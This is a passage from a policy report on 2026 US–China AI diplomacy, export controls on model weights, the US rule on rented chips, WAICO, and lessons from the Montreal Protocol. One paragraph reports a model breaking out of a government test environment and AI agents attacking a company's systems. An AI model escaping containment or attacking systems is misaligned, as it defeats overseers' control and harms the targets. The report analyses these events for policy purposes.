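He also wants to make passing the review a condition for selling any model in the United States, which he thinks would give China a reason to cooperate. Losing the American market would hurt a developer that sells hosted access there, but one that gives its weights away has less to lose unless it hopes to charge American customers later.

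## What have the United States and China done, separately and together?

In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times and agreed that their governments would discuss AI risks and warn each other about serious incidents. During the same months, each government tightened control of technology that the other country's companies want. The two countries haven't agreed on a standard for releasing weights or on any limit to AI development.

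### What both governments confirmed

Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi went to Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The clearest results of the May meeting were on trade, with the two governments chartering a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, but the two governments made the specific commitments in September.

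The White House announced two commitments on AI in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry announced the same two commitments. These seem to be the only specific commitments on AI that both governments have confirmed. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

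The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it respected the American wording. Although the name matters little, the discrepancy is a reason to be careful when one side describes what the other has agreed to.

According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the channel has no announced start date, and neither government has specified which incidents it covers or what each side would have to share. Events in 2026 show why those details matter. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites. Both were accidents, and a government could report something similar without admitting to bad intentions. The Vapor Panda campaign, by contrast, was a deliberate attack by a spy group linked to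 China. If Washington had raised it through the channel, Beijing would probably have denied involvement.

Still, a channel between governments suits open models better than one between developers, because governments hear from victims and security companies.

### What only one side reported

Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be shared testing, the second of the four levels of coordination. But this was an American expectation, and it is unclear from the published accounts of the meeting whether the exchange took place.

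The two sides emphasised different things afterwards. Global Times (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi asked for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. According to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI, but Washington had not yet published its own readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

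The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' account doesn't mention this. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with such an agreement, but it wasn't a promise about weapons.

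The phrase "minimum guardrails" also can't be assumed to be agreed language, because it doesn't appear in The Korea Times' quotations from the White House fact sheet or in Global Times' account of the Shenzhen meeting.

None of the reported joint commitments covers the release of model weights. The exchange on testing would come closest, particularly if the testers compared ways of removing a model's safeguards before testing it. Even then, each government could learn from the other's methods and still let its companies publish any weights they like.

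### Neither leader offered to slow down

In a speech at the APEC summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI and anything else that might hold it back, Interfax-Ukraine reported, citing Fox News. He conceded that AI has some bad elements that need careful management. In September, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

This position is compatible with the two commitments, because neither restrains anyone, but it conflicts with nearly everything in the proposed treaties and with the third step of Amodei's pacing plan, in which governments seek a deal with China. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On that view, a pause would make the United States less safe.

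Beijing talks about safety more readily than Washington, but the Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings don't mention slowing development either. They include a call for AI to remain under human control, which a government can support while its companies train models as fast as they can.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, while work on the incident channel continued, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence.

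The clearest description is in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export

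The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the size criteria in China's draft export controls with a separate rule for models trained on "important data", which makes the draft look narrower than it is. According to Akin, a model trained entirely on unrestricted data could still need a licence because of its size.

No Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, and only four had met the second. ChinaTalk lists them as Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek's and Z.AI's models were smaller, but their next ones may be as large, and Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The second test could therefore soon cover most of China's leading developers.

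The third test is much vaguer, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to rank the models. A model can qualify on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or usage, so a small, cheap model could need a licence just because it is popular. This might cover DeepSeek's Flash models, which attackers seem to prefer and which a test of size or training compute would miss.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on China's most sensitive data and, in its biomedical part, techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. It would also ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The commerce ministry argues that malicious-code technology in the hands of non-state groups could threaten "the shared security of humanity",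 according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This argument resembles that of American advocates of non-proliferation.

The catalogue was still a proposal when Akin described it on 20 November, five days after the deadline for comments. Its adoption does not seem to have been announced since.

One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad, even under deals they had already begun. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that the duty covers licensing a model's weights to a foreign user as well as selling the rights to the model. It also covers a change of control, which ChinaTalk connects to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Chinese authorities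 had the deal reversed after a security review.

ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. It thinks Beijing wants to find out what companies are exporting before deciding what to license.

### Would the draft stop companies publishing weights?

The draft treats the same model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users:

| How a covered model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
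|---|---|
| Website, app or API run from China | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a phone or laptop | Outside the controls |
| Weights handed to a foreign customer | Needs a licence |
| Model installed on the developer's own servers abroad | Needs a licence, possibly an automatic one |
| Weights already public | Exempt |
| New weights for anyone to download | Unclear, with automatic licences promised for open-source work |

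The effect of the last two rows depends on whether publishing weights counts as an export. If it doesn't, a company can avoid the controls by publishing its model, because the model is then public and exempt. If it does, the company needs a licence before publishing, and the outcome depends on what "automatic" means.

The ministry has said that companies with automatic licences can go ahead once they register. In Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the analyst Alex Colville says it is unclear what this means in practice. He also thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies, which many users need because they can't run the largest models themselves. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that companies can't rely on the easier procedures until the final rules are in force.

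ChinaTalk noted that the registration form has a question about exports that don't involve a contract. A company that posts weights online has no contract with the people who download them, so the ministry may expect companies to report these releases.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, almost three weeks after the registration duty began. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the second threshold. So the interim rules didn't prevent a very large open release, though the release doesn't show whether Moonshot had to register the model.

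If automatic licences work as promised, Beijing will learn about a release beforehand but won't formally judge it. Officials may now find out about a release only when it becomes public, so advance notice could give them a chance to ask a company to hold back a dangerous model.

### What Chinese companies changed

Several developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. DeepSeek's release policy followed on 3 December.

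Ding and Anderson present the weaker cyber abilities as a response to the government's proposal. That is plausible, because the draft would ban exports of AI that can produce sophisticated malicious code, and a company can't be sure whether the ban would cover a good general-purpose model. But the timing suggests that the draft isn't the whole explanation. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training and launched the model about a week after the ministries published the draft. It must have decided to remove the data before then, so the draft could explain the decision only if officials had told Moonshot what was coming.

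Alibaba's decision is even harder to interpret. Alibaba had withheld the weights of an earlier top model before the draft existed, and it may simply earn more by charging for access. The decision slows the spread of Alibaba's best technology, but the company could reverse it with the next model.

Chinese officials are also working on rules for developers at home. In early November, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planner, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines, and China intended to build in security measures during development. Such rules would go further than export controls because they could affect how companies train models for Chinese users.

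### American restrictions on models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, directed Anthropic to restrict access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that foreign nationals could not use them, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The department dropped the restriction in less than four weeks, and a Shenzhen government bulletin of 6 July listed the reversal among recent trade measures. Anthropic could restrict access and later restore it only because the models were closed.

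The order also restricted nearly the opposite of what China's draft would. It limited foreigners' use of a hosted model, which the draft would leave alone. The draft would control the transfer of weights, which American companies rarely publish for their best models. Each government has therefore targeted something its own companies could withhold. An agreement that counted only one of these controls as "restricting access to AI" would look unfair to the government that chose it.

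The July debate over Kimi K3 was about whether Americans should be free to use Chinese open models. Supporters of a ban worried about dependence and hidden flaws, while Microsoft's letter and Amodei opposed one. So far the debate has led to a much narrower measure. On 24 July, the date on Microsoft's letter, the secretary of homeland security signed an order to remove DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies' computer systems.

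The public learned of the order only on 19 October, so some reports treat it as new, but MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* explains that it had applied since late July. The order also bars agencies from buying DeepSeek's products, or other companies' products that use its models. It doesn't cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, though some of them already had their own bans. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that agencies can ask for exceptions and that the secretary will review the order every year.

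The department worries mainly about data, because DeepSeek stores users' information in China, where the authorities could obtain it. This is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's app, but it doesn't apply to an American company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers and sends nothing to China. The department also argues that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026). That argument could cover such a company, but nobody has published solid evidence of a backdoor in one of these models.

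TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the Chinese government objected that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology. The ban matters less for coordination than this reaction suggests, because a government can refuse to buy a product and still negotiate about its safety.

### The November rule on rented chips

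The US measure that most affects open developers concerns chips. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but it was less clear whether they could legally rent them in another country, as Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly done.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers indirect arrangements, such as a customer that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

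The threshold corresponds to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. In 90 days, 750 of them could therefore perform roughly

750 × 10^15 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than DeepSeek-R1 took to train, but less than a third of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the largest Chinese models. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take the same chips about ten months, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take more than four years. So the rule allows useful small models to be trained on rented American chips without a licence, but makes it hard to train a frontier model that way.

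The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a company that tried to avoid the limit by renting just under it from several suppliers would have to use unlinked data centres. Those are much less useful for training than for answering users' questions.

Suppliers will also need a licence to ship any advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Shipments are exempt from this rule if the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

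The rule's legal basis may be uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that export controls don't apply to providing computing power as a service, because the customer receives no goods or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also supported a bill to give it this kind of authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The department stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

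The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, as the rule's expected effective date. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders met anyway and spoke warmly of each other, so the dispute hasn't ended the talks. But the United States was trying to slow Chinese AI in the same week that it discussed AI safety with China.

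### Parallel restraint or rival controls?

On an optimistic reading, these measures have a good deal in common. Both governments now accept that some AI is too dangerous to share freely, and both worry about attacks on critical infrastructure. China's threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches one in an American rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights. Chinese officials said they had looked at international practice when they wrote the draft. Two countries with similar domestic rules can sometimes turn them into an agreement by promising not to weaken them.

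The similar rules never operated together, however. American officials didn't enforce the January 2025 rule, and the Commerce Department formally withdrew it in the November rule on chips.

A government's restraint is better judged by what it stops its own developers from doing at home, and by that standard neither government has done much. China's draft would let Moonshot train a model of any size, use it in China and sell access to it abroad. The June order left Americans free to use Anthropic's models, and the November rule limits Chinese companies' computing power but not OpenAI's. China's planned safety standards could change this, and so could mandatory testing in the United States, but so far most restraint has come from companies.

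Some of China's criteria, such as low training cost and wide use, also look more like measures of commercial value than of danger. ChinaTalk puts the controls on large models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, though it notes that Xi doesn't separate that goal from national security. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, thinks Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. If so, Beijing would want to keep those abilities from rivals but wouldn't necessarily be willing to give them up.

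The two countries' controls therefore look more like rivalry than shared restraint. The outright bans on exporting malicious-code technology and dangerous work on pathogens are the main exception, because they address harms that both countries would suffer.

Rival controls can obstruct even modest cooperation, such as American and Chinese testers examining each other's open models before publication. A Chinese developer that sent a covered model's unpublished weights to an American laboratory would probably be exporting technology under the draft, and might need a licence. Automatic licences would be available for joint research that uses overseas resources and for work on international standards, and such tests might qualify. Testing through an API would avoid the licensing problem but wouldn't show what someone could do after retraining the model.

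Some of the new measures, however, would be useful to an agreement. The chip rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, and inspectors would need the same information to look for hidden training runs. China's registration system could give Beijing advance notice of large releases. If the governments agreed that no company should publish a model that failed a particular biological test, China could add such models to its catalogue instead of creating a new system. For now, each government collects this information for its own purposes and has no duty to share it.

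Beijing would also have to want such an agreement. Webster argues that open releases bring China foreign users, goodwill and investment, and put pressure on expensive American competitors. He doubts that fear of domestic dissent would lead Beijing to stop the releases, because the party already tightly controls the Chinese internet. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might, though they evidently hadn't by August. So if the United States asked China to withhold weights, it would be asking China to give up an advantage to prevent harm that, at least in the known cases, has fallen mostly on others.

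The chip rule could make that request harder to accept. Webster notes that Chinese developers struggle to serve their users and train new models with the chips they have. A developer that can't rent enough chips to host its own models has one more reason to publish their weights, because other companies can then run the models, as happened with Kimi K3. To persuade China to keep its most capable weights private, Washington might have to offer Chinese developers some of the computing power that the November rule is meant to deny them.

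## What do countries that rely on open models want from an agreement?

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model, so an agreement between the United States and China about model weights would largely determine what they can run. These countries want cheap, capable models that no foreign company or government can take away. Hackers attack these countries too, so their governments might accept some limits on what developers publish.

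### Why they value a model they can download

Adapting an existing model to a local language costs far less than training a new one. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Continuing its training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text would therefore take

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^11 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

or less than 1% of the original computation. It would also fit under the cap of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues want for further training of existing models.

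The Japanese internet company Rakuten seems to have done something like this. In March 2026 it launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the government's AI programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files revealed DeepSeek V3 underneath. These files describe a model's design, such as the number and size of its layers, so Rakuten could have copied the design and trained its own weights. But that would have cost far more, so it probably started from DeepSeek's weights.

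Another Geniac model, from the laboratory Abeja, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. So is Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model for Southeast Asian languages, though its developers have also built versions on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Singapore needs some company to publish good weights, but not necessarily a Chinese one.

Downloaded models let a health ministry keep patients' records in the country. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) links the appeal of Chinese models in developing countries to this kind of digital sovereignty, as well as to low prices and the freedom to modify the models.

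The June order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models showed how quickly a government can cut off access to hosted models. A business in Mumbai that had just moved its work to Fable 5 would have needed a replacement at once, while one that ran a downloaded DeepSeek model would have been unaffected. The order lasted only a few weeks, but nobody outside the American government could have known that in advance.

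Downloading a model only partly protects a country, because the country still needs new versions and expensive chips. A company in Indonesia or Brazil could download the weights of Kimi K3 from China without needing anyone's permission, but under the November chip rule the US government could stop it from buying the hardware to run them.

### If the two powers withheld new weights

People could keep using the weights they already had, but those models would fall further behind. Suppose open models are 4 months behind on the day an agreement begins, and nobody publishes a better one for a year while closed models keep improving. The lag is then 16 months. If the length of cyber task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the longest task an open model can complete goes from 1.8 times shorter than the frontier to

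2^(16/4.7) ≈ 10.6

times shorter. With a doubling time of eight months, it goes from 1.4 times shorter to 4 times. A Kenyan bank that defended itself with an open model would be in a much worse position against attackers who had stolen access to a closed one.

The bank could rent a closed model instead. So withholding weights might not greatly reduce what these countries can do with AI, as long as the price was reasonable and both suppliers kept serving them. But they would lose control over the models they use, and they would have to trust the two governments that had just made the agreement without them.

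That trust may be hard to get. American and Chinese companies each have a reason to serve customers the other has dropped, and this rivalry protects countries that can't build their own models. An agreement to withhold weights would reduce that rivalry and push users of free models towards paid ones. The agreement could look a lot like a cartel to the Indonesian or Brazilian government, even if the American and Chinese governments sincerely wanted to prevent attacks.

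A treaty between two countries doesn't bind the others. They could refuse to make their cloud companies remove forbidden models, and they could pay someone else to build new ones. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, is the obvious candidate. Shivam recounts that in March 2026 Nvidia brought Mistral, India's Sarvam and others into the Nemotron Coalition, which pools data, research and computing power to build open frontier models. The US government could order Nvidia to stop helping, but it couldn't give that order to Mistral or Sarvam.

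Scher and colleagues estimate that these substitutes would need a couple of years to catch up with the frontier. But Mistral and other developers could start from the public weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and train them further, much as Rakuten apparently did with DeepSeek's. An agreement between two powers might therefore hold for a year or two, and then depend on whether France and the European Union had joined.

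### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has founded an organisation that appeals directly to countries without a frontier developer. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote AI cooperation and help make the technology beneficial, safe and fair.

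The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No member of the G7 or the EU signed (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, joined at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported.

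Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* does not list Japan, Singapore or India among the original signatories or the eight countries that followed. A country can therefore build its flagship model on Chinese weights without joining China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), so WAICO's membership is a poor measure of which countries depend on those weights.

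The organisation is new. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes it as already established in July, but China's legislature approved the agreement only on 6 November, and China was the first country to ratify it. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have mixed up the two dates.

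WAICO's powers look modest. IT之家, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, calls it a platform for exchange and cooperation. Its first priority is to help developing countries build AI skills and get access to the technology through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and support the UN's role in governing AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect developers, block a release or make a member share a model.

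WAICO's stated position on open models is supportive but vague. According to IT之家, it will "encourage" members to build an open-source ecosystem together. A speaker at the Shanghai conference that opened the day after the signing pledged that China would provide open-source, high-performance models to the world, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called open source an important way to spread AI's abilities, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026).

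None of this obliges China to keep publishing weights. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Chinese bodies already differ about this. The planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body is drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. The article also warns that an institution able to spread Chinese models could also ration them.

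At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. His request suggests that WAICO membership does not already guarantee this access.

The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. This seems plausible for technical standards, because a country that gets its models, training courses and standards from the same supplier will find it expensive to switch later. But the lack of formal authority also makes WAICO a weak place to agree on limits. Its organisers have promised that joining won't put "unnecessary" constraints on a member's AI development, and a member that disliked a release standard could cite that promise against it.

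China has also invited rivals to join. The European Commission told national experts in October about an invitation, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States before the Shenzhen summit. The EU has already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Pax Silica could matter as much as WAICO to a country that wants to run open models, since it would still have to pay for chips even though the weights are free.

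### The UN and the India summit

Nearly every country outside WAICO belongs to the United Nations. In August 2025, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which set the terms for a new international scientific panel on AI and a new global dialogue on governing it. The panel's 40 experts assess research and report on it each year, but they don't prescribe policy. The dialogue lets governments and others discuss AI, but it can't require a company to test a model or a country to share one.

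According to TNW, the United States argued at the July 2026 dialogue that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Neither position gave other countries what they would need for a bargain, because the United States offered no shared standard and China did not promise to keep supplying its models.

The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, had a similar limit. It focused on spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary.

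The scientific panel could still be useful to countries that rely on open models. If the United States and China announced that a new model was too dangerous to publish, Kenya's government, for example, would have no good way to check whether they were protecting the public or their own companies. A panel with members from many countries could examine the evidence, if the developers and government testers were willing to share it.

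### Access in return for release standards

Countries without a frontier developer could agree to apply a shared release standard at home, stop their cloud companies from hosting models that failed it, and withhold funding from developers who ignored it. In return, they would help write the tests and get the weights of every model that passed, along with hosted access at a known price to those that didn't. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a comparable exchange of restraint for peaceful technology.

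Countries that rely on open models have their own reasons to want release standards. The Vapor Panda campaign hit organisations in at least 14 countries, and many governments have fewer people to repair the damage than the US government does. They would probably also ask for early access to the best cyber defence tools. An agreement could reserve places for hospitals and banks in poorer countries in programmes like Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with selected defenders.

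Whether hosted access is good enough depends on how likely a supplier is to withdraw it. Suppose a closed model is worth $10 million a year more to a ministry than the best open one, and losing it suddenly would cost $50 million. Renting is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is below

10 / 50 = 20%

a year. If the ministry keeps a downloaded model ready as a backup and this halves the damage, it can tolerate a chance of 40%. The open models that already exist therefore make the bargain easier to accept, because a country that loses access has something to fall back on.

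| What the country gets | Who can cut it off | What it has left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Nobody, once it has a copy | A working model that gets older |
| A closed model on local servers | The developer or its government | Perhaps a copy, but without updates or the right to use it |
| A closed model on foreign servers | The developer or its government | Nothing from that supplier |

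### Who would guarantee the access?

A developer's promise isn't enough, because its government can override it. A government order in June forced Anthropic to restrict its models regardless of its contracts with foreign customers, and a Chinese developer would have to obey Beijing's export controls once they are final. The American and Chinese governments would therefore have to make the promise themselves, and each would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security. That exception would leave customers with little protection, since the June order was itself a national security measure.

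WAICO and the UN have no frontier models to supply, but they could record promises and publicise breaches. A publicised breach might embarrass China more than the United States, because China has made generosity with AI part of its diplomacy.

Countries could ask for access that is harder to withdraw. A developer could deposit a closed model's weights in a secure data centre in a neutral country, whose operator would keep the service running if the developer's government ordered a cut-off. But the weights would become a target for thieves, the operator would need a lot of American-designed chips, and the developer could still refuse to deposit the next version.

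The countries could also reserve the right to abandon the release standard if a supplier cut them off. This threat is reasonable for an ordinary programming model, especially if they were ready to fund Mistral. But it isn't credible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because publishing such a model would endanger a country's own people.

Two guarantors would be better than one. If American and Chinese suppliers both promised to serve every participating country, a country cut off by one could still turn to the other, and the agreement would preserve some of the rivalry that protects customers now. But WAICO's members include Russia, Iran and Cuba, and Washington is very unlikely to guarantee them access to its best models. The more realistic outcome is two overlapping groups of customers, with countries like Indonesia and Brazil trying to belong to both.

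All these arrangements give countries less assurance of access than a downloaded copy, which needs no guarantor. Countries that rely on open models would therefore accept a narrow release standard much more readily than a broad one. If the standard withheld only models with dangerous biological abilities, they could still download nearly everything they use now. Developers could also publish versions trained without the dangerous material, which would translate Swahili and answer tax questions just as well.

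## What happened in earlier agreements when suppliers stood outside?

Governments have previously tried to restrict refrigerants, encryption software, nuclear materials and synthetic DNA, all of which suppliers outside the rules could also provide. The treaty that protects the ozone layer was the most effective at dealing with those suppliers, while the United States eventually relaxed its encryption controls because of them.

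### The Montreal Protocol's threat against outsiders

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. A country that stayed out of the treaty could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else, so production might have moved there.

The treaty has two defences against this leakage. It limits what each member consumes as well as what it produces, where

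consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the Montreal Protocol, a member that closes its own CFC factory and imports the same amount hasn't complied. The treaty also required members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting 1 January 1990 (UN Environment Programme, *Article 4*).

The economist Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains how such a ban changes a country's choice. Without it, a country does best by staying out and letting others pay to protect the ozone layer. With it, the best choice depends on how many others have joined. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country $30 million a year, and that losing all its foreign trade in these goods would cost $100 million. If members account for a share m of that trade, joining pays when

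100m > 30

or once members account for more than 30% of it. Each country that joins after that makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

A threat of trade sanctions only works if outsiders believe it. Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so harsher ones are less believable. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was believable mainly because of leakage. Imports would have undone members' efforts to give up CFCs, so members wanted to keep foreign CFCs out anyway. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) notes that members never had to carry out the threat. It also worked on Russia, which had already joined but threatened not to comply. The other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and that was enough.

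Members also paid poorer countries to join. Since 1990, rich members have covered developing countries' compliance costs through a fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in 1991. Barrett considers the payments important for fairness, because without them the treaty would have punished poor countries for not solving a problem they might have little interest in solving.

The Montreal Protocol had unusual advantages, as Barrett acknowledges. Ozone loss harms every country, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Moonshot and OpenAI have no substitute to sell if governments stop them training larger models, and people disagree much more about the danger of AI than they did about ozone loss.

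Governments in the Montreal Protocol had planned to ban imports of products made with CFCs, even if the products contained none. Experts concluded that this wasn't feasible, since a customs officer can't tell whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with AI in uncertified countries has the same problem, because nobody can tell from a finished car whether its designers used Kimi K3.1 Pro.

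### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol required all production of CFCs to end by 2010. Around 2013, emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, began to rise. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise by combining air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma with simulations of how the atmosphere carries gases. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers couldn't locate the source of all of the rest because few stations measure the air often enough near other possible sources.

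The violators this time were companies inside a member country. The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, and *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, by the American environmental group NRDC, calls atmospheric monitoring the treaty's main backstop. Inspections had worked less well. Chemistry World's *New production breaking the Montreal Protocol demands a concerted response* reports that campaigners contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its ingredients. Eighteen confirmed using CFC-11, and several said they had received warnings before government inspections.

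China's government and industry acted after scientists published the evidence. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, no higher than before the rise. They think the drop avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But eastern China may have been left with up to 112,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 that had been produced but not yet released. That stock is the closest parallel in this case to published model weights, because it will keep causing harm after the violation has stopped, although unlike weights it can't be copied and will eventually run out.

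Illegal trade continues too. UNEP (2026) counted 1,107 cases reported by late April, 321 of them in the previous year. The increase may partly reflect better reporting.

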